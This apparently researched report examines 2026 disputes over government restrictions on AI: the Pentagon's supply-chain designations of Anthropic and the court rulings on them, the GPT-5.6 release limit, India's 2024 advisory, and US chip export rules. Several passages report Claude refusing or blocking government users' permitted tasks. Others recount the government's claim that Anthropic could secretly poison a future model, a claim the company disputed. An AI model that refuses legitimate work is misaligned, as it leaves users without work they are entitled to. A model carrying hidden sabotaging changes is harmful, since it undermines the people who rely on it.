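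Anthropic therefore had three days' warning that a designation might come, but it had heard only a demand about contract terms. It did not know that the Pentagon would accuse it of being able to sabotage military software, so it had no chance to answer that accusation.

### What each statute requires

Congress passed the first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after lawmakers became concerned in 2010 that the global trade in information technology left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can also use it. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out most of § 4713's terms.

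| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function to, or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may do similar things to an information technology product, extract data from it, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who must recommend exclusion | Specified Pentagon officials, jointly, relying on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, jointly |
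| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | None beforehand under the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision |
| What the agency may skip if the matter is urgent | No separate rule for urgent cases | The agency head may temporarily delay notice, but must give it as soon as practicable afterwards |
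| Court | A federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Section 3252 relies mainly on checks inside the government and on reports to Congress. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, thought Congress had chosen this design because it expected most targets to be foreign adversaries, who generally have no due process rights. Section 4713 gives the supplier a chance to respond, but an agency head can postpone it by declaring the matter urgent. Because only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under section 4713, Anthropic had to bring two cases, and winning one would leave the other exclusion in force.

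### The injunction of March 26

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. Seventeen days later, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders. The Pentagon could still lawfully stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The government appealed on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. According to Wiley Connect, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the civilian government, announced on April 3 that it was restoring Anthropic's products. A court had undone most of the restriction for civilian agencies in about five weeks.

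The lawsuit had also begun to narrow the restriction before the judge ruled. Justice Department lawyers told her that military contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the designation did not stop a contractor from using a general Claude licence to write software for a national security system. Hegseth's post had banned both uses, and he never withdrew it. The government's lawyers would not agree to an injunction against the post, so cautious contractors had to decide whether to rely on a lawyer's statement in court or obey the Secretary's public order. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts about working with the company.

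### Due process under the *Mathews* test

On August 27 Judge Lin granted summary judgment, meaning she decided the case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including that the Pentagon should have heard from the company before acting.

For that question she used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. A court weighs the private interest the government is taking away against the government's own interest, including the burden of extra procedure. It also considers how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk. The test assigns no fixed weights, so the result depends heavily on the facts.

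Although nobody has a right to a government contract, damage to a company's reputation counts as a loss of liberty if the government also takes away some legal right, a rule lawyers call "stigma-plus". The designation labelled Anthropic an adversary of the United States, and together with the social media orders it ended the company's right to compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had found the same kind of liberty interest in a case brought by Hesai, which the government had listed as a "Chinese military company". Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

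Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The company produced detailed evidence that this was impossible, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. To change anything, the company has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before deployment.

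Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received Hegseth's written determination only on March 19. On March 17, Michael still claimed in a court declaration that the company might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, on March 24, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future versions. This serious factual mistake lasted about a week once the two sides exchanged evidence, and Anthropic could have corrected it in a letter if anyone had asked. However, the government kept the designation and changed its reason, so an earlier hearing might have corrected the memo without changing the decision.

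Officials can sometimes act first and hear objections later. For example, a suspected terrorist group might move its money if officials warned it of a freeze. But Judge Lin held that the government must show a specific need for urgency, and she found none. The Pentagon had already tested the version of Claude it was using, and it would decide for itself whether to deploy the next one. Secrecy didn't prevent advance notice either, since the government later filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

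She accepted that many section 3252 designations could lawfully go ahead without a prior hearing. But she objected to skipping one for a domestic company that did a lot of business with the federal government when the government could not explain the hurry. The Pentagon's own timetable supports her objection. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and it is hard to see how a few weeks of notice would have put operations at greater risk than that continued use.

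### Skipped safeguards and a four-page record

Judge Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She read the statute as aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had openly refused two contract terms. The Pentagon had argued that a company so hostile in public might secretly poison a future model. She concluded that the Pentagon had no evidence for this inference, and that any supplier of opaque AI software could in theory do the same.

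The Pentagon had also skipped two safeguards. Hegseth wrote that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any, and his letters to Congress omitted the discussion that the statute requires. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. He said that his office had taken over AI assessments in a reorganisation, but he did not say that the Pentagon had changed the regulation.

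The government argued that these procedural errors were harmless, meaning that they made no difference, although a heading in the order describes them as conceded. Judge Lin applied a strict standard, under which an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the decision. She could not rule out that Hegseth would have changed his mind with better information. This may overestimate his willingness to reconsider, since he had announced on February 27 that his decision was "final", but a rule that excused officials because they had already made up their minds would reward them for refusing to reconsider. The government separately conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic.

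The government's whole rationale was in a memo Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a vendor's due diligence report, which contained no evidence of the alleged risk. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "we are very close here". In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

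The government told the court that it worried about hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. That makes it hard to accept that officials negotiated with Anthropic because a deal would remove the risk. Judge Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext and held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

### Why the judge cancelled the designation

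The government asked Judge Lin to send the designation back to the Pentagon and leave it in force while officials repaired it. The D.C. Circuit had done this for Hesai and in older cases about terrorist designations. Judge Lin refused because the agency in those cases had made only procedural errors, while the Pentagon's designation was itself unlawful. She vacated the designation and Hegseth's February directive.

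Judge Lin also granted a permanent injunction, because vacatur would not cover the President's order and agencies might start following it again. The government pointed out that it had stopped enforcing the measures, which can sometimes end a case, but she noted that it still defended them and refused to promise not to repeat them. Under her reasoning, an agency cannot avoid a ruling by stopping enforcement, at least where it stops only because a court has ordered it to.

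She cited as evidence that cancellation was safe that the government had identified no harm during more than five months under the preliminary injunction. This is good evidence about civilian agencies and private contractors, but weaker evidence about the Pentagon's own systems, because the exclusion under section 4713 remained in force throughout.

Although Anthropic won on other claims, the judge rejected its claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for several agencies, including Commerce and NASA, on a statutory claim because they had taken only interim steps to stop using Claude.

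### The D.C. Circuit refuses a stay

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on March 11 to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The court refused on April 8, thirteen days after the California injunction. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's need to secure AI technology during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They did not decide who was likely to win, but they agreed to hear the case quickly and held oral argument on May 19.

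Meanwhile, the Pentagon gave Anthropic the hearing it had postponed. On March 19, it sent Anthropic a supplemental notice with supporting materials. On April 17, Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rescind the designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026). Hegseth refused on June 3, three months after the exclusion. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reports that the company complained it should have heard about the refusal sooner.

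### The decision of September 25

The appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, who had written the Changji Esquel ruling on export controls, wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority held that any error in claiming urgency to avoid giving notice was harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes its main reason: Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and so could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The majority therefore did not need to decide whether Hegseth had properly invoked the urgency provision. It also rejected the due process claim, holding that the need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic afterwards.

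The harmless-error argument has some force, because Anthropic did eventually see the evidence, respond to it and get a decision. But it gives agencies little reason to provide notice on time. An agency could skip the hearing, reject the company's objections a few months later, and then cite that rejection as proof that the hearing did not matter. A later hearing also differs from an earlier one because by then the official has publicly committed himself and the company's customers have started to leave. Anthropic similarly argued in July that the June decision could not cure the defects in the original one, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process*.

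The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" in the evidence for the Pentagon's concerns. It pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. A dispute about an overseas military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would perform when they needed it. The majority responded to the argument that Anthropic has no kill switch by saying that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

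This is a fair argument that a risk exists, since a military that depends on Claude will want new versions and may not detect everything that training has changed. It is a much weaker reason for skipping notice, because a risk that arrives with the next model leaves time for written notice and a reply.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's reason for rejecting milder measures. He had chosen a "clean break" over a slow and expensive inquiry into every way contractors use Claude. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer had argued the Pentagon could simply stop buying the product. But one of the government's concerns was subcontractors' use of Claude, which would not end just because the Pentagon stopped buying it.

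Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the exclusion a "spectacular overreach", according to Newsday. Her written opinion concentrated on the statutory definition, where "manipulate" appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". From that context, she read the word as meaning deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The majority read it as skilful control, which requires no bad motive. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, a supplier that openly enforces a contract term could become a national security threat whenever the Pentagon finds the term unreasonable.

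CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) notes that the dissent dealt only with the definition. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, had good reason to mention any support the dissent offered on notice or urgency. Anthropic's argument about the missing hearing therefore has less support from the three judges than the 2-1 vote might suggest.

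### Where the two rulings conflict

The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. Section 3252 requires "an adversary", while section 4713 covers "any person", so a company could fall under section 4713 but not section 3252. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition.

The courts' disagreement about less intrusive measures comes mostly from how much each was willing to take on trust. Judge Lin wanted evidence that someone had considered the alternatives, while the majority accepted a sensible reason for not examining them in detail. Differences between the statutes explain little of this disagreement because both require the same written finding, although Section 3252 requires a fuller explanation to Congress.

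The courts also drew different conclusions from the same events. The D.C. Circuit took the episode over the military operation as a sign that Claude might not be dependable. Judge Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. She also discussed Claude's refusal of requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Neither incident is strong evidence that the company would sabotage a weapon system, though both could worry an official who needs software to work without refusals or disputes.

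Deference explains part of the conflict between the rulings. CCIA quotes the majority as giving "more deference" to national security assessments. Judge Lin said the designation failed even under the most deferential review, because a court can defer to an agency's judgment only if there is some evidence for it.

The constitutional rulings are the hardest to reconcile, since the same First and Fifth Amendments apply to both statutes. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, while Judge Lin found that it had acted because of what the company said in public. She may have reached a different conclusion because she was reviewing a wider set of measures. A government-wide ban and a boycott by contractors are harder to explain as a response to a contract dispute than an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

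That does not resolve the conflict over due process. Judge Lin knew Anthropic could ask for reconsideration, but she held that a later hearing was not enough unless the government had shown real urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly. The published evidence better supports Judge Lin's position, because the Pentagon had operated under the same restrictions for a long time and kept negotiating after declaring an emergency.

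### Appeals and the position in December 2026

Together, the two rulings produced a partial correction. Judge Lin's ruling removed the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and one designation, but the other designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Even on an expedited schedule, the D.C. Circuit ruled almost seven months after the exclusion, when the 180 days that the Pentagon had originally allowed for removing Claude had already passed.

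On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says in its petition that Hegseth justified the urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that it received less protection than courts have required for alleged foreign terrorist organisations. The petition was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

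The government complied with the preliminary injunction in California. At both sides' request, its appeal was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August judgment as well. Both exclusions could therefore remain in dispute for years.

Congress could settle the dispute over the definition by adding the word "adversary" to section 4713, or by stating that a supplier's motive is irrelevant. Specifying what an agency head must show before delaying notice would be more useful for correcting mistakes. The D.C. Circuit resolved that issue on harmless-error grounds, so the next agency to claim an "urgent national security interest" will have little guidance on what the phrase requires.

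## Restrictions made by request: GPT-5.6 in 2026 and India's 2024 advisory

Judges could examine the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic because officials had put it in writing. In late June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied. India's government issued something between a request and an order in March 2024, an advisory telling online platforms to get permission before releasing under-tested AI models. The limit on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and India's permission requirement lasted 14, but India's restriction is much easier to assess because critics could read the advisory.

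### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The Information reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff about the limit on June 24. Altman also discussed the model that day with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Twelve days earlier, Lutnick had sent the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market.

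OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 companies. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent the government a list of names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's announcement of June 26, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used milder wording, referring to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

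In the same announcement, OpenAI opposed making the arrangement a long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. OpenAI had agreed to the arrangement because it thought cooperating was the quickest way to a general release.

The limit may have been too broad, because it covered the cheaper models, Terra and Luna, as well as Sol, the most powerful. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so "Mythos-like" capability is a poor reason for restricting Terra. However, OpenAI also reported strong gains for all three models on ExploitGym, which tests how well models exploit software flaws. Officials may have had good reason to examine Terra and Luna too, but they have not explained why all three needed the same limit.

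Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If those changes closed a serious gap, the delay was worthwhile. Outsiders have little evidence to judge whether they did, and they may not get more. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews.

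### The voluntary scheme in the order of June 2

OpenAI presented the limit as a stopgap until the government finished a review scheme that President Trump had ordered on June 2. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

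A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model early to "trusted partners," and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order doesn't limit how long the public then waits, although press reports usually describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models, but this disclaimer applies only to the section that sets up the scheme. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argues that rejecting preclearance means nothing if the government can severely restrict a model that skipped it. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer cannot sue under it if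 officials misclassify its model or keep it for longer than 30 days.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete, and the next day officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on it. The companies agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. Models under review stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and even the developer's staff have limited access.

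By early September, OpenAI was using the scheme for its next model, Astra. Altman called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was by then asking the White House to publish the framework. The White House still had not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

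Publishing the cyber benchmark would help developers train models to pass it and might show attackers what to try, so keeping the test itself secret is easy to defend. The government's reason for also withholding the definitions, the timetable and the way to dispute a finding is less clear. A company outside the August meetings cannot tell whether its model is covered, so it cannot point out that officials have put the model in the wrong category.

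### India's advisory of March 1, 2024

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and many of Modi's supporters objected to the answer. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. On March 1, a few weeks before a general election, his ministry sent platforms an advisory without public consultation and told them to comply immediately.

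Under the advisory, platforms needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. They had to label such models as fallible and prevent their AI from producing unlawful content, permitting bias or discrimination, or threatening the integrity of elections. They also had to mark synthetic media that could be used as misinformation. The ministry asked each platform to report within 15 days on what it had done.

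Start-up founders and investors objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move. Pratik Desai, who had spent years building AI tools for Indian farmers, called it demotivating. Lawyers and digital rights groups asked what law allowed the ministry to require permission. India's Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post if they follow due diligence rules, but it does not set up a licensing system for AI models. The ministry had not defined "unreliable", and since every language model makes mistakes, the word could cover all of them. It had also given no criteria for permission and no deadline for deciding on applications.

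Chandrasekhar acknowledged that the advisory was not legally binding and described it as a signal of future regulation. But the text warned of penal consequences for platforms that did not comply, so a large platform could reasonably worry that ignoring the ministry would endanger its legal protection.

On March 4 Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only large platforms needed permission and that start-ups were exempt. He called the process an insurance policy for platforms, because consumers could otherwise sue them over untested products. His post narrowed the restriction within three days, but the advisory itself contained no such exemption, and another official could have read it literally. Anthropic's corporate customers faced similar uncertainty in 2026, when government lawyers described Hegseth's ban more narrowly than he had.

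On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the 15-day report and the permission requirement, which could have kept a product off the market. Platforms still had to warn users that under-tested models might be unreliable, and the duties on unlawful content, bias, elections and synthetic media stayed. Companies could carry out these remaining duties by themselves, but the duties were still vague and still came from an advisory of doubtful legal force. In October 2025 the ministry used the ordinary rule-making process for synthetic media, publishing draft labelling rules and inviting comments.

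No court or independent reviewer took part in this correction. Critics could quote the exact words they objected to, and the ministry could fix the worst problem by deleting a requirement. Critics had no such text in the case of GPT-5.6.

### Nothing to appeal

A company can normally challenge a US agency under the Administrative Procedure Act only if there is a "final agency action". The Supreme Court said in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) that this action must complete the agency's decision-making and either determine rights or obligations or have legal consequences. A request usually has no such effect, because the company can lawfully refuse it. The agency therefore has no duty to give reasons or compile a record, and a judge has no decision to cancel.

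The government can also deny that it restricted anything. When reporters wrote that OpenAI had received approval for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The official may be right about the law, but the statement is hard to reconcile with events in June, when the government was clearing OpenAI's customers by name.

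OpenAI was as unlikely to complain afterwards as Anthropic had been to sue over the June order. The businesses that lost access had more reason to object, but they had received no decision and did not know why some companies were on the list and they were not. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics worry a system without published criteria or an appeal lets the government discriminate between companies.

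### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

The First Amendment gives US courts one way to decide whether a government request is in effect an order. In the early 1960s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The commission argued that it had only given advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers, reasoning that people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

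The Court returned to the issue in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, of telling the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the claim proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" intended to punish or suppress the plaintiff's speech. Courts consider the official's language, tone and power, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

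Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, writes that lower courts had been deeply divided over what counts as informal censorship, and argues that *Vullo* should end the division. ("Jawboning" is informal pressure by officials.)

The government's power over releases is the strongest ground for challenging the GPT-5.6 request. Neither White House office can block a release, but Lutnick had just used export controls to block one. The other facts help a challenger less, because officials reportedly asked, nobody has described an explicit threat, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. Kessler's July warning to companies that bypass the voluntary process came too late to have influenced OpenAI, but the next company to receive a request will probably know about it.

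A challenger would also have to show that the government wanted to suppress speech. Even if a court accepted that a model's answers are speech, officials could say they were concerned about what GPT-5.6 could do to computer systems, whatever opinions it expressed. A claim over GPT-5.6 would therefore probably fail. A claim would be much stronger if an official had asked a company to withhold a model because of its political answers. The events behind India's advisory come closer to that, although US constitutional law does not apply there.

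*Bantam Books* might help an OpenAI customer in one respect, because the publishers won even though the commission had sent its notices to someone else. But under *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people seeking an injunction over pressure on a third party must show that the government probably caused their injury and will probably cause another. OpenAI's public statement that it acted at the government's request would help show causation. However, a limit that ends after 13 days leaves little time to get an injunction, and once it ends, the customer would have to show that another request is likely.

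### Would stricter procedure drive officials to requests?

A serious objection to reforming emergency orders is that reform could lead to fewer formal orders and more restrictions that nobody can review. If an official has to write down reasons, accept an expiry date and defend the order before a reviewer, making a request by phone becomes more attractive.

The timing of the GPT-5.6 request seems to support this. Four members of Congress questioned the Anthropic order on June 18, a customer sued over it on June 23, and news of the request to OpenAI came out two days later. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, so the request may have had little to do with that order. Officials also had few procedural duties to avoid. Commerce could have imposed a formal restriction by sending OpenAI an "is informed" letter,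 with no hearing and no published reasons. Officials still chose a request, so procedure cannot be the only reason they prefer requests, and keeping procedural duties light will not stop them from making requests.

Stricter procedure could even make requests easier to refuse. Refusing is dangerous when the government can respond with an unexplained letter backed by criminal penalties. If officials had to justify that letter to an independent reviewer within days, a company with good evidence could refuse more safely. Some pressure would remain, because the government has other ways to reward and punish a company. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* found no specific legal authority behind an earlier White House intervention over Anthropic's Mythos, and attributed the government's leverage to the threat of a worse relationship.

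Requiring a hearing before an emergency order would give officials a strong reason to avoid orders, because the hearing would delay action they need to take quickly. A hearing held afterward would not cause that delay. Officials would still have to explain themselves, which some would prefer not to do, but unlike a request, an order would bind a company that refuses to comply.

Congress could also require any official who asks a developer to delay or limit a model to record the request in writing, with the reason and an end date, and to report it to a congressional committee. Some officials would still make requests in conversation and leave no record, so developers would need a clear right to disclose what they had been asked. OpenAI, one of the largest AI companies in the world, disclosed the request it received, but a small developer that depends on the government's goodwill might well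 keep quiet.

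## US export rules on AI chips that were issued first and revised later

The Commerce Department has published several of its restrictions on AI chips in full, whereas critics of the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 had no text to examine. Publication did not make the restrictions easy to correct. The largest, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, remained law for 18 months after Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Commerce relaxed three other 2025 export restrictions much faster, but mostly because of trade negotiations with China, not because anyone had shown the restrictions were wrong.

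### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. China could not legally buy the best American AI chips, but officials worried that smugglers would bring in chips sold to other countries, or that Chinese companies would rent chips in those countries.

Until then, exporters had needed licences for these chips mainly when shipping to China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule extended the requirement to the whole world, but companies could usually ship to 18 close allies, such as Japan and Germany, without a licence. BIS would normally refuse applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. For all other countries, it would normally approve applications until the country had received its allocation of computing power, equal to about 50,000 of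 Nvidia's H100 chips over three years, and refuse them after that. Small orders were exempt, and data centre operators could apply for a general authorisation to build abroad.

The rule also controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but not models with public weights or closed models less powerful than the best public one. As public models improved, more closed models would have automatically become exempt. This is a sensible way to keep a restriction up to date because nobody has to petition or sue. However, someone still has to decide which of two models is more powerful.

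The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the rule effective on publication but gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, to comply with most of it, and a year to comply with a few provisions. Public comments were due on May 15 too, so companies would have had to start complying on the day the comment period closed, before BIS could read the last comments.

### The objections and the announcement of May 13, 2025

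Chip companies, cloud providers and foreign governments objected to the rule. The European Commission complained that it split the EU's single market, because 17 of the 27 member states were outside the favoured group. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries with a limited allocation would turn to Chinese suppliers.

The objection that the rule was too broad was stronger than the warning about Chinese suppliers, because Portugal and Poland faced the same kind of limit as countries where smuggling was a much bigger concern. The warning depended on whether China could make enough chips to export. In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China.

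On May 13, two days before the compliance date, Commerce said in a press release that it would rescind the rule and had told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the decision came amid protests from industry and US partners and allies. President Trump was also beginning a tour of Gulf states that wanted far more American chips than the rule would have allowed.

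Commerce published no new evidence that diversion was less of a danger than BIS had thought in January. A new administration gave more weight to sales and diplomacy, as companies and governments with access to it had urged. Their criticism of the country groups may still have been right. But the public cannot tell from the press release whether Commerce thought the rule was too broad or the danger of diversion was exaggerated, and each would call for a quite different replacement.

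### A rule that stayed in force without enforcement

The Commerce Department's press release did not repeal anything. The web page stated that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF version stated that it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to determine the announcement's legal status. GAO answered a year after the press release, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

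Commerce argued that it had only taken the first step towards a repeal and that the Diffusion Rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the repeal was complete. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished but treated the decision not to enforce the rule as separate and final. It contrasted this decision with a grace period for student loans, during which the Education Department suspended penalties for missed payments but borrowers still owed the money and interest still accrued. Commerce, however, was acting as though the Diffusion Rule no longer existed. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and that Commerce had to submit it to both houses of Congress before it could take effect.

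GAO cannot compel Commerce to comply. The law firm Pillsbury wrote after the decision that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions for compliance". A company that ignored the Diffusion Rule faced little immediate risk of a penalty, because the agency responsible for enforcing the rule had promised not to. A later administration could have penalised the company for exports made in the meantime, although the government's own announcement would have given the company a good defence.

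Companies that wanted to use the rule's permissions were in a more awkward position. The Diffusion Rule had created new licence exceptions, including one for sending chips abroad for development, production and storage. An agency's promise not to punish people for breaking a rule does not clearly tell them whether they may still rely on the rule's exceptions. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity from May 2025 onwards about parts of the rule that had written earlier BIS guidance into law.

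The protection against China may also have had a gap. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever that company is located. Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for about 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Nobody has established that the unenforced rule caused the confusion, but this kind of problem can be expected when an agency declines to enforce a rule that replaced older requirements and does not restore them.

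BIS was slow to finish the repeal. It sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, according to *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The government's published agenda described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI. BIS withdrew the draft fifteen days later, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), which found no explanation.

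On November 19, 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. The repeal was part of a new interim final rule on chips in foreign data centres. BIS kept the exception for chip development and production, and the worldwide reach of a provision covering chips made abroad with American technology. Companies had waited 18 months to learn which parts of the abandoned rule BIS would keep.

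### Three quicker reversals in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below earlier US limits so that it could sell the chip in China without a licence. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later, the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion, mainly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

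Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person, and on July 14 the company announced that the government had promised to grant licences for H20 sales to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that blocking these sales would help Huawei. Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal on Chinese magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

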